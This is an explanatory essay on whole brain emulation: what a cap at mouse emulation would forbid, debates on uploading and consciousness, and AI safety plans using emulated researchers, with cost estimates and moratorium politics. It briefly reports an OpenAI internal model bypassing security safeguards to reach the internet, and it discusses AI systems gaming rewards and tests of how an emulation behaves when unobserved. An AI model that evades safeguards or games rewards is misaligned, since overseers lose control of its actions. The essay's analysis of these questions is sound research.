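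Life history matters too, because people with post-traumatic stress disorder relive particular events, and a brain with no past has none to relive. *Evolution, Emotion, and Episodic Engagement* argues that emotional disorders are connected to two uniquely human abilities, re-experiencing past events and imagining future ones in endless detail. A generic emulation might have the circuits for both but nothing personal to remember or dread. Giving it an invented history would not be straightforward because, as Nestler and Hyman note, stress and childhood adversity are linked to many different disorders, and most people who go through them stay well.

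Some of what happens in a mental illness happens outside the brain. The adrenal glands, above the kidneys, produce the stress hormone cortisol. In *Subcallosal area 25*, Banai Tizkar, McIver and colleagues (2024) report that raising cortisol in area 25 of marmosets quickly made the animals less excited about rewards and more sensitive to uncertain threats. The brain also affects the body, and Wallis and colleagues found that silencing area 25 lowered the monkeys' heart rate and blood pressure even when nothing was frightening them. An emulation would need a virtual body that produced hormones and responded to the brain.

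Predicting a drug's side effects would require simulating even more of the body. An accurate brain emulation might have shown that xanomeline reduces psychosis, but probably not how badly the drug upsets the stomach. A model of the brain alone also can't show whether a pill will damage the liver or break down before it reaches the brain.

A single generic emulation would also fail to show how patients differ in their response to treatment. If a drug helped a third of people with depression, the emulation might respond like the third who improved or like the rest. Researchers could vary its genes and wiring to create a population of emulated patients, but only if they knew which differences matter. They could also fit models to individual patients, though these contain far less detail than an emulation.

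Symptoms that develop slowly may be the hardest to reproduce. Schizophrenia usually appears between the late teens and early thirties, and Nestler and Hyman think it probably originates in brain development. An emulation of an adult brain would start after much of that development was over. Even an ordinary eight-week course of antidepressants would take more than 18 years to run at the speed of the Fudan University simulation, which was 1/120th of real time. Faster computers could shorten the wait, but they would not make the model's plasticity more accurate. If the model's synapses changed slightly too much each day, after eight weeks researchers might not be able to tell the drug's effect from the accumulated error.

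## What could only a human emulation show?

Medicine is only one reason people give for emulating a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, also expected it to give neuroscientists an ideal test bed and engineers new designs for computers. They thought copyable brains could transform the economy, that people might keep back-up copies of themselves, and that philosophers could test theories of mind and personal identity. Zanichelli and colleagues name basic science, clinical testing and safer AI as motives, but deliberately leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. Both matter a great deal to the Carboncopies Foundation, an American non-profit that promotes brain emulation. In *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the foundation looks forward to doctors testing treatments on a model of the patient's own brain, and eventually to preserving minds when the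 tissue fails.

Some of these hopes require emulating only a mammal, some require emulating a human, and others require emulating one particular person. An individual emulation keeps the memories and character of one brain, while a generic emulation draws on data from many individuals and doesn't reproduce any one person's.

| Motive | Mouse | Generic human | Individual human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how mammalian circuits work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
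| Brain-inspired computer design | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Testing drugs | Partly | Better | Better |
| Explaining language and abstract reasoning | No | If it can learn to speak | Yes |
| Copyable workers | No | After training | Yes |
| Planning one patient's treatment | No | No | Yes |
| Studying a person's own memories | No | No | Yes |
| Surviving as an upload | No | No | Disputed |
| Hearing what it is like to be an emulation | No | If it can learn to speak | Yes |

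### Language and reasoning

A human emulation would not by itself explain how people talk or think. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that building one requires detailed knowledge of the brain's parts and the rules they follow, but little understanding of how the whole works. Researchers could build an emulation that solved logic puzzles and still not know how it solved them.

Psychologists would learn more from experiments on a human emulation than from experiments on living people. They could give the emulation the same puzzle a thousand times, resetting it each time to its state before it first saw the puzzle. They could also change one word of the question and trace the effect through the emulated brain until the answer changed. Psychologists now have to compare different people, who also differ in vocabulary, schooling and mood.

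Under the narrow cap, researchers could still model the language areas, and perhaps the entire cortex. But a cortex alone lacks the brainstem circuits that keep it awake, and holding a conversation with it would be hard.

### A human brain or a particular person?

Sandberg and Bostrom set different tests for generic and individual emulations. A generic human emulation should show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of people. An individual one should resemble the original brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. If the original was an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise the emulation.

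A mouse emulation could also reproduce a particular individual. If a mouse learned a maze and its emulation then ran the maze correctly at the first attempt, researchers would know that their scan had captured a memory. A cap at the mouse would allow that experiment, so researchers could still study much of how brains store memories. But the cap would rule out using emulation to study the kind of memory that a person can recount.

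Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic because no single brain is likely to supply enough data, so modellers will almost certainly have to pool data from many. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second, but implanted electrodes usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time. He regards moving a whole identity onto a computer as a further, more speculative step.

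A human emulation needs an accurate connectome, which has to come from a person's brain. If memories are stored mostly in the wiring, the emulation might include some of that person's memories. Carboncopies and a partner organisation offer $100,000 to the first team that can read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses, but nobody had won by December 2025.

If modellers averaged the wiring of many people instead, the emulation would probably know no language, because people store words in different patterns of connections. Someone would have to teach it, as parents teach a child. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, simulating five years of childhood would take 600 years.

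A generic emulation would not help plan an individual patient's treatment. It would have no past of its own to remember, and it would not let any particular person live on as software.

### Surviving as an upload

Mind uploading means moving a particular person's mind from their brain to a computer. Some supporters see it as the whole point of brain emulation. Carboncopies traces its origin to the 1990s, when Randal Koene, then a student, began asking whether the workings of a particular mind could move to another medium. It wants the technology to arrive soon enough to benefit people alive today.

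Whether uploading would save anyone's life depends on whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Chalmers (2014) treats these as separate questions in *Mind Uploading*. He imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed, producing a digital Dave alongside the biological one. Most people would say that the biological Dave is the real one and the digital Dave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave.

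One answer is that a person survives as whatever most closely continues them, so the digital Dave would be Dave only if the biological one had gone. Oddly, this makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Another answer is that memories and character are what matter, and both Daves have them. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

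Some neuroscientists doubt that a human emulation would be worth having. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Caitlin Lienkaemper calls uploading a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul and says that she is her body as much as her thoughts. Her colleague Catherine Liang warns that uploading would be catastrophic if it merely copied people while the originals died.

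The cap would forbid human uploading, and work on mice could only be practice for it. Carboncopies' *Your Questions are Welcome!* predicts that the first uploads will be small animals, followed later by human volunteers in a medical trial. The cap would stop the work before that trial. For someone who believes in uploading, that could be a larger loss than everything else in the table. But it is not a loss to science, and we could not measure it by experiment, because the digital Dave would insist that he was Dave whether or not he was right.

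Mapping human brains would stay legal under the narrow cap, so a person who died while it was in force could have their brain preserved and scanned in the hope that a later government would repeal the cap.

### Asking an emulation how it feels

A human emulation could describe its experience. Researchers can train a mouse to press a lever when it sees a light, but the mouse can't tell them whether a pain is dull or sharp, or whether the world has begun to seem unreal.

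Researchers could show a human emulation a very faint picture, then restore the emulation to its state before the picture and repeat the test many times with fresh random noise. In some runs it would say it had seen the picture, and in others it would say it hadn't. By comparing the complete activity of the brain in the two sets of runs, researchers could find out what leads a person to report seeing something. Neuroscientists already do similar experiments with living people, but they can record from only a tiny fraction of the brain.

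The emulation's reports might also protect its welfare. Early emulations will have faults, and some might cause suffering. One with badly modelled hormones could feel permanently ill. Alan Jasanoff of the McGovern Institute asks how a virtual mind would avoid virtual versions of the suffering that biology causes. A human emulation could report the problem, but a mouse emulation with the same fault might only sit still. Since the cap would let laboratories run emulated mice in large numbers, a warning from a human emulation built by the same methods could help them find the same fault in those mice.

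All of this assumes that the emulation's words describe real experiences. A computer can print "I am in pain" without feeling anything.

### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

Chalmers gives the best-known argument that an accurate emulation would be conscious. He asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts until no neurons are left. Each part responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The person behaves normally throughout and, if asked, says that nothing has changed.

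If the person ended up without consciousness, they must have lost it either suddenly or gradually. Chalmers thinks a sudden loss very unlikely, because it would mean that replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, could end a rich conscious life. If consciousness faded, there would be a stage at which the person saw only in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. They would be completely wrong about their own experience even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds that hard to believe too, and concludes that consciousness would most probably remain.

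He infers that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. He uses this to answer the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. Wetness depends on the material, but some properties don't, which is why a simulated computer is still a computer.

The argument assumes that an electronic part could reproduce everything a neuron does. Chalmers admits that if some of it is impossible to compute, no such replacement exists. In the fading case, the person's insistence that nothing has changed is not independent evidence, because Chalmers designed the replacement parts to preserve everything the person says. Someone who already doubts that electronics can support experience could accept that the person would be badly mistaken and blame the operation. Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*,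 sees little reason to suppose that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, or any at all.

### The reply from integrated information theory

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a reason to think that a digital emulation would feel nothing. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts physically affect one another as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. A small circuit with feedback can have a phi above zero, while a larger circuit without feedback can produce the same outputs with a phi of zero.

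Brains are full of feedback, but in an ordinary computer each transistor responds to only a few others, whatever program is running. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, by the roboticist and philosopher Shanahan (2015), quotes the view of Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch that such a machine would break up into many tiny systems with low phi. Their paper *Consciousness* (2014) concludes that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

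The objection applies to conventional computers but not to silicon itself. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends IIT, allows that an artificial brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. A supporter of IIT could therefore agree with Chalmers about a brain whose neurons had been replaced by chips in the same places, connected in the same way. They would disagree if the chips instead passed their signals to an outside computer that did the computing, even though the two brains would say exactly the same things.

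Shanahan tries to turn this against the theory. He imagines secretly replacing Tononi's brain with a digital simulation. This "Twin Tononi" would go on defending IIT until someone showed him a scan of his head. Shanahan argues that the twin would then drop his claim that a digital brain can't be conscious, because he would still be certain of his own consciousness. Tononi and Koch treat a person's knowledge of their own consciousness as beyond doubt. But the real Tononi's phi plays no part in making him say that he is conscious, since his twin says so for matching reasons with almost no phi. Shanahan asks why we should believe Tononi and not his twin.

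*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) repeats a reply from IIT's defenders that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, while the substituted system could not. This explains how Tononi can be certain about himself, but it doesn't help an outsider tell him from his twin. A commenter in an online discussion of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* adds that introspection gives a biological brain no better grounds for its belief than a simulated brain has, because both introspect by the same steps.

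### How much would its testimony settle?

Testimony supports one theory over another only if the theories make different predictions about what the witness will say. Chalmers's view predicts that an accurate emulation of a woman who says she is conscious will also say it is conscious. IIT makes the same prediction, because the emulation reproduces the processes that move her lips. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely before hearing the emulation speak should still think so afterward.

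A human emulation's words would still be stronger evidence of consciousness than a language model's, which might talk about feelings only because people wrote about theirs. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) explain that behaviour alone is weak evidence, because a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible conversation would talk like a person without having anything like a mind. They argue that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, then anything that physically has the right organisation is conscious, even if we call it a simulation. But researchers would confirm that an emulation had the right organisation by examining its workings, which they could do without asking it anything. Supporters of IIT still wouldn't be convinced, because they think consciousness depends on the organisation of the computer's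 hardware.

A working human emulation would count against some other theories. If consciousness helped to produce behaviour through a process that no computer could reproduce, an emulation should fail to behave like a person. Sandberg and Bostrom write that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that the same mental states can exist in different materials. This claim is too strong, because IIT also predicts that the emulation would behave like a person, but implies that it would lack the mental states.

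An unexpected answer could be more informative. If a generic emulation began to wonder why colours look the way they do, even though its teachers had never mentioned inner experience, that would suggest that such puzzlement comes from the human brain's organisation and not from copying other people. It still wouldn't show that the emulation saw colours. If an emulation spoke normally about everything else but had no idea what anyone meant by pain, most researchers would look for a bug in the emulation.

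People might be persuaded anyway. Chalmers predicts that once friends and relatives carry on as before after having parts of their brains replaced, few people will seriously doubt that they are conscious. The narrow cap would not prevent such replacements, because a prosthesis for one region is not a whole-brain emulation. Some researchers are already working on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

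The outcome of the dispute over IIT is more likely to depend on research with living people, which the cap permits. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* argues that it will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness rather than on how sophisticated machines become. Lienkaemper cautions that even a measure of consciousness that worked in human brains might not work in machines, but an emulation's claim to be conscious would not remove that doubt.

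### Evidence at a price

A cap meant to prevent artificial suffering would also forbid one way of investigating whether emulations can suffer. If they can't, the cap would block useful research without preventing any suffering, and nobody could run a human emulation to find out. This objection would be serious if the emulation's testimony could answer the question. But anyone who agrees with Chalmers already expects an accurate emulation to be able to suffer, and a supporter of IIT would disregard whatever it said.

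The reply is that such evidence does not justify the harm that gathering it could cause. If an emulation can suffer, the experiment that proves it has already harmed someone, and the first emulation to give clear answers would probably come after many faulty ones that could not give them.

Shanahan's story illustrates how people judge that risk. He supposes that someone tortures Twin Tononi and then restores the biological brain, with the memory of the torture. Shanahan then offers Tononi $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before he is restored. If IIT is right, no one will feel any pain, and Tononi loses nothing by accepting. Shanahan doubts that even a poor and devoted believer in the theory would accept. Refusing wouldn't show that IIT is false, since a small chance of being tortured is reason enough to turn down $10,000. That chance is also a reason not to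 run the experiment on someone else.

Researchers could study a human emulation without torturing it. They could emulate a volunteer, give the emulation pleasant surroundings and stop whenever it asked, which is a request a mouse could not make. The volunteer's consent would not settle whether the experiment was ethical, however, because the emulation might be a different person, and it could give its own consent only after it had been switched on.

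For people who already believe that emulations can feel, the case for accepting the drawbacks of human emulation is stronger when the question is what causes emulations pain. A few human emulations might reveal a painful fault shared by millions of emulated mice. But a laboratory worried about its mice could also run fewer of them.

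## Which AI safety strategies need an emulated human?

Some AI safety researchers want human emulations for the work they could do, whether or not the emulations would be conscious. These researchers fear that an AI system much more capable than people could pursue goals that harm us. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals match human values, and it might take less work for an emulated person than for an AI built from scratch, because the emulation would reproduce the processes that give people their values.

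In May 2023 about thirty researchers met in Oxford to consider whether AI safety was a good reason to speed up work on brain emulation. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), this strategy could work only if advanced AI did not arrive very soon, if a concerted effort could achieve emulation much sooner, and if hurrying did not create new dangers. People have proposed at least four ways of using human emulations for AI safety, and stopping at the mouse would rule out all of them.

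### Emulating people before building advanced AI

Anna Salamon presented the most ambitious plan in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do.

Salamon argues that AGI would be hard to control because anyone with enough computers could copy it, faster computers would make it think faster, and it could work on improving its own design. She expects most of its possible goals to be bad for us, because a more capable mind rearranges more of the world to suit itself. Developers could copy and speed up an emulated person in the same way, but they would largely know that person's values.

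Suppose one country builds emulations four years before its rivals, the lead Salamon says the United States had with the atomic bomb. If it runs them a thousand times faster than a living brain, its emulated researchers get 4,000 years to design a safe AGI before anyone catches up. They would also find it easier to keep up with AI, because emulations speed up whenever their hardware does, so the programs they were testing would not seem to them to get faster every year.

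Salamon doesn't expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated people could build AGI sooner than living ones, so such a world would end up either with AGI or with a permanent halt to research. In the meantime, copies of a single person might seize power together, or competition might favour emulations stripped of everything but their job skills. She still thinks emulation would probably improve our chances. She is least sure that emulation can come before AGI, partly because the same research could speed up brain-like AI.

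An emulated mouse could also run a thousand times faster, but it still couldn't design a safe AI. The plan needs a brain that can do research and understand why safety matters. Salamon has copies of specific people in mind, though a generic human emulation might be enough if someone educated it first.

### Running copies of trusted researchers

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, has a narrower plan, often called the "uploading moonshot". It would copy people who already work on alignment and run the copies faster than living brains. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue he took part in, Dalrymple called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

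As a shortcut, Jacobjacob suggested training a large neural network to predict brain activity the way language models predict words. Thiergart objected that the network might match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in a new situation. Dalrymple largely agreed. He would rather build the copy from measurements of the brain's physical parts, so that its behaviour followed from those parts and not from whatever pattern a network happened to learn. Sandberg added that people know roughly how human minds go wrong, but this knowledge helps only if the copy works like a human mind and isn't merely "humanish".

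The plan therefore depends on the difference between an emulation and a simulation. The cap would allow a convincing simulation of an alignment researcher, but the main reason for trusting an emulation would not apply to it.

This plan requires emulating a specific researcher, because expertise comes from years of training and colleagues trust someone based on how that person has behaved. A generic human emulation would have neither the expertise nor the track record, and an emulated mouse could never acquire them.

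The copy would also have to keep learning. Dalrymple has said that an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories, if its software failed to reproduce how synapses change. Such a copy could answer questions within its expertise but could not spend a year working on a problem. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, responded to the dialogue with *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He doubts that anyone can upload a person without first figuring out how the brain's parts work.

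### Making an emulated person smarter

An emulated researcher would be no more intelligent than the original. A third plan is to emulate a trustworthy person and make the emulation more capable in small steps, checking after each one that its character has survived. If this worked, it would produce a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that still cared about people. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an online post, opposes the research because partial progress would speed up AI, but it describes a finished human emulation as very helpful because the emulation might raise its own intelligence and then somehow prevent AI from killing everyone.

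The plan to enhance an emulation relies on it having human values at the start and being able to tell when a change has damaged them. An enhanced mouse emulation would be more intelligent, but it would have no concern for human welfare to preserve.

Working in software would make some of the checking easier. If a change made the emulation callous, its developers could return to the previous version. They could also ask an unmodified copy to judge the modified one. But after enough changes, the unmodified copy would be judging a mind far beyond its understanding, as people would be with any superintelligence. Salamon warns that once developers start editing brains, the brains "can become inhuman fast".

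The most detailed critique of these plans is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Djbinder points out that even small chemical changes alter people's personalities. Making someone much smarter would be a far larger change, and its effects might be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose architecture the developers chose.

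The choice of person would matter a lot, so this plan also calls for an individual emulation, or a generic one with a long record of good behaviour. One participant in the online discussion *A world of competing human emulations* argues that large differences in power have always led to abuse, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever before. A person who behaves well among equals might not behave well as the only superintelligence.

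### Studying an emulation's values

A fourth plan is to study the emulation itself. Developers who want an AI to respect human values can't fully describe those values. They could rewind an emulation, vary a moral dilemma, and trace how its brain reached each verdict. They could then check whether an AI's judgements depended on similar considerations.

Mice have motives, such as hunger and the urge to care for their young, but they don't keep promises or ask whether a law is fair. The plan needs a brain that can make moral judgements. An individual emulation would have values from the start, though only one person's. A generic emulation would learn many of its values from its teachers, so researchers studying its values would partly be studying those of its teachers.

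Djbinder doubts that an emulation would add much. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people, whereas scanning a brain for emulation would destroy it. These methods are good at finding out what people value, but less good at showing how a brain arrives at a judgement. Nobody has shown that aligning an AI requires knowing how, so the argument that stopping at the mouse would lose something important is weaker for this plan than for the others.

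Djbinder sets aside longer-term uses, such as having emulations take part in a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what it values before doing anything irreversible. A permanent cap at the mouse would rule this out, but a temporary one would do less harm because a long reflection is supposed to be slow.

### What would an emulated researcher cost?

Djbinder estimates that running one human emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used for AI, with a central estimate of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, and the emulation could think at most about five times as fast as a person. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much.

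Djbinder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the rough calculations and the writing, and labels the appendices as Claude's. Most of the arithmetic is right, but the main text makes the cheaper estimates look more reliable than they are.

The number of chips depends mainly on memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a model that can learn needs roughly 32 bytes to describe each one, for a total of over 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes). Storing some of the numbers less precisely would reduce this total to about 3.5 petabytes. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would then need about 44,000 chips, slightly more than the top of djbinder's range.

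According to the appendix, the lower estimates of 10,000 and 20,000 chips already assume that developers could delete many of the weakest synapses, though the main text presents this as a possible further reduction. The appendix also says that nobody has validated such deletions in realistic brain simulations. They would be especially risky in an emulation of a particular person, because some of the deleted synapses might hold part of that person's memory.

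The table's first four columns follow the memo's appendix. The last column extends the memo's method to all three cases and shows the highest speed the chips could reach if they exchanged signals instantly.

| Synapses deleted | Memory | Chips | Cost per hour | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 17 times human |
| Some | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 9 times human |
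| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4 times human |

The chips must update every neuron 10,000 times for each second of brain time. With 20,000 chips, each chip updates about 4.3 million neurons in about 11 millionths of a second. At nine times human speed, these updates would take all the available time. Djbinder's limit of five times human speed leaves reasonable time for communication between chips, but the cheapest emulation could not run that fast.

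The speed limit weakens Salamon's plan the most. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives emulated researchers 20 years of thinking time rather than 4,000. The limit also weakens the uploading moonshot, though 20 years of extra thought could still be valuable.

Running one emulation continuously for a year would cost about $350 million, far too much to pay for ordinary labour. But an emulation that ran faster than a human could still be worth the money when each step of the work depends on the one before, because five ordinary researchers can't do five years of one person's work in a year. A government that badly wanted a particular researcher's help could afford a few emulations.

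The price also assumes today's computing costs, although human emulations are many years away. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the cost of an hour of emulated work would fall to the $200 wage in 11 to 15 years. Cheaper computing would not help emulations compete with AI, because AI would run on the same chips. Djbinder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

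A laboratory would therefore pay for an emulated researcher only if it trusted the emulation more than the AI. Djbinder expects developers to test their AI systems much more thoroughly than anyone could test an emulation, and warns that slightly faulty copying could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". But testing has not made AI systems reliably obedient. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that one of OpenAI's internal models bypassed security safeguards in 2026 and gained unauthorised access to the internet. An emulated researcher might have done the same.

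Developers might reduce the computing needed by training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. Djbinder cites an estimate that a brain's useful work takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to simulate its biology. But the imitation would be a simulation, so Thiergart's objection would apply to it. To train it, the laboratory would also first have to run the emulation that the cap forbids, perhaps for years of the emulation's own time.

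### If governments halted AI development

Djbinder expects human emulation to arrive after AGI. It is probably decades away without AGI to speed up the research, and even with AGI it would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year. By then, other AI systems might be far more capable than any emulation. Djbinder concludes that emulations could help as advanced AI arrives only if governments stopped AI development long enough to build and use them.

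In the memo, djbinder guesses a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that the world could sustain a moratorium. That makes a 1 per cent chance of both. If both are true, djbinder assumes that having emulations would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 10 percentage points.

Spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would make emulation arrive only about nine days sooner. Djbinder estimates a 0.3 per cent chance that those nine days would decide whether emulations arrived before the moratorium collapsed. Multiplying the three figures gives a risk reduction of about three in a million, which djbinder considers poor value for money.

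A cap could do much more harm than that, because it would prevent emulation instead of delaying it by nine days. If emulations take 12 months to build after AGI, and a moratorium has a constant monthly chance of collapsing and lasts 12 months on average, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting long enough to build them. With djbinder's other guesses, forbidding emulation would then raise the risk of catastrophe by about 370 in a million, more than a hundred times the reduction from spending the $100 million. If the moratorium were certain to last, the increase would be 1,000 in a million.

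Emulation research can therefore be a bad investment even if we would lose a lot by forbidding it. But the figures depend almost entirely on guesses. If both of djbinder's 10 per cent chances were 1 per cent, the loss would be a hundred times smaller. Governments that could agree to halt AI might also agree to lift the cap, and the loss would then be the delay and any preparation the cap had discouraged.

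The moratorium would also have to come at the right time. If governments halted AI before it could do much of the neuroscience, they might have to maintain the moratorium for decades while people finished the work. If they waited until AI could build emulations within a year, that AI might already be dangerous.

A moratorium would affect the four plans differently. If it were secure, living researchers would have plenty of time, so running copies of them at five times human speed would add little. The extra speed would matter more if the moratorium were fragile. Either way, enhancing an emulated person would still appeal to anyone who thought ordinary people could never solve alignment.

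Public calls to slow AI grew much louder in 2026, but nothing close to such a moratorium was in place by early December. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that American lawmakers introduced a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently and create a government department to police the industry. Two months later, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence.

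The companies have gone further than the law requires. Business Standard reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. djbinder assumes that building emulations would take a year. Six weeks is about an eighth of that, and only one company has committed to the delay.

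Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to make safety testing compulsory and let a regulator block the release of dangerous models. That could slow some releases without halting development. OpenAI proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A law that applied such limits to emulations too would allow copies of researchers but eventually stop anyone from enhancing them.

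International agreement has made less progress. VOA reports that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. At a summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general asked countries to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. He said the aim was "not to stop innovation", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

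### Making an emulation safe without mistreating it

Even a lasting moratorium might not let developers use human emulations ethically. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine that AI causes a series of disasters in the late 2030s and governments ban more advanced systems. By 2080 a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and it starts on humans. It combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one generic emulation, Emma. Her thoughts are incoherent at first, and she passes through a stage that resembles dreaming or psychosis before she can think like an ordinary adult.

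OpenMind then has to make sure Emma is safe. Its engineers trick her into believing she has escaped, to see whether she will harm anyone. When she makes a bad choice, they erase her memory of it, adjust her brain and test her again. They use stress and fear to train her out of unwelcome thoughts. They delete many copies of her, and get more work from the others by resetting them to a state in which the copies believe they have just come back from a holiday.

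Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, keeps her under surveillance, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political say. She might also suffer harms that people can't imagine, because her mind has developed so differently from theirs.

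Several of these wrongs come directly from attempts to make Emma safe. For example, OpenMind has to deceive her to learn how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such a mind until they know how to align it ethically, though they don't claim that doing so is impossible.

OpenMind might reply that it could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad answer that doing someone a favour doesn't generally excuse wronging them. Pleasure for a later copy also wouldn't benefit the copies the company had already deleted.

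djbinder's figures make the scale of Emma's treatment unlikely. At one stage she goes through about 10 million years of experience in just under two years. At five times human speed, that would require about a million copies running at once on 20 billion chips, 200 times the number of chips djbinder expects to exist worldwide at the end of 2027. But deceiving, confining and deleting even a few copies would raise the same objections.

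Salamon suggested restarting an emulated person again and again to find out how they behave, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. Emulating an alignment researcher who volunteered might avoid some of these objections, if the volunteer's consent also counted for the emulation. But developers who warned the emulation before every test would learn little about how it behaves unobserved.

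A laboratory that refused to run such tests would have to trust the emulation because it resembled someone trustworthy, which would be risky if djbinder is right that small copying errors could change a person's character. The cap would therefore sacrifice the most safety benefits if developers are willing to treat emulations badly, or can copy people so accurately that the tests are unnecessary.

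Bradley and Saad apply the same ten challenges to the successors of today's language models, in case those systems also deserve moral consideration. The cap on emulation would not protect these systems, and if it led developers to rely on them more, it could shift the mistreatment from emulated people to other AI.

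## What could a mouse emulation do for AI safety?

Developers train many AI systems with rewards, which are scores for how well the system is doing. Choosing what to reward is hard, because a system can learn to earn the scores in ways its developers never intended. Mice learn from rewards too, using reward signals generated by circuits deep in their brains. Some AI safety researchers hope that developers can learn from those circuits how to give an AI system better goals. This work doesn't need a human emulation, and much of it may not need any emulation.

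### How innate drives steer learning

The most detailed theory comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, has almost no knowledge at birth and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes. It contains the innate drives and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals.

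Adam Marblestone, who co-founded the non-profit Convergent Research, explains the theory in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. He writes that the learning parts of squirrel and human brains have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception because their steering subsystems reward different things.

Innate rules can't refer to things an animal only learns about later. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. His shame would come largely from the steering subsystem, but no gene specifies what a scientist is. This is a version of cognitive science's symbol grounding problem.

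A circuit for parenting in mice shows how Byrnes's solution might work. Scientific American describes experiments on a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus that contain galanin, a signalling molecule. Virgin male mice normally attack and kill pups. When researchers activated the galanin neurons, the males groomed the pups instead. If Byrnes is right, a mouse would learn about pups in roughly these steps:

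1. Crude detectors, present from birth, respond to simple signs of a pup, such as its smell.
2. Their signals activate the galanin neurons, which set off parental behaviour.
3. The detectors also pull the mouse's attention to the pup and away from whatever else was on its mind.
4. Other circuits, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors, receive signals from many neurons in the cortex and try to predict when the galanin neurons will fire. Inputs that help the prediction grow stronger, and the rest fade.
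5. Eventually something the mouse has learned about, such as the place where it left the nest, can set off the parental response when no pup is in sight.

The third step matters because the predictors learn from whatever the animal is thinking about. Byrnes gives the example of a person daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the spider didn't seize the person's attention, the brain might learn to be afraid of Taylor Swift.

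The galanin experiments support only the second step. The others apply Byrnes's general theory to a case he didn't choose.

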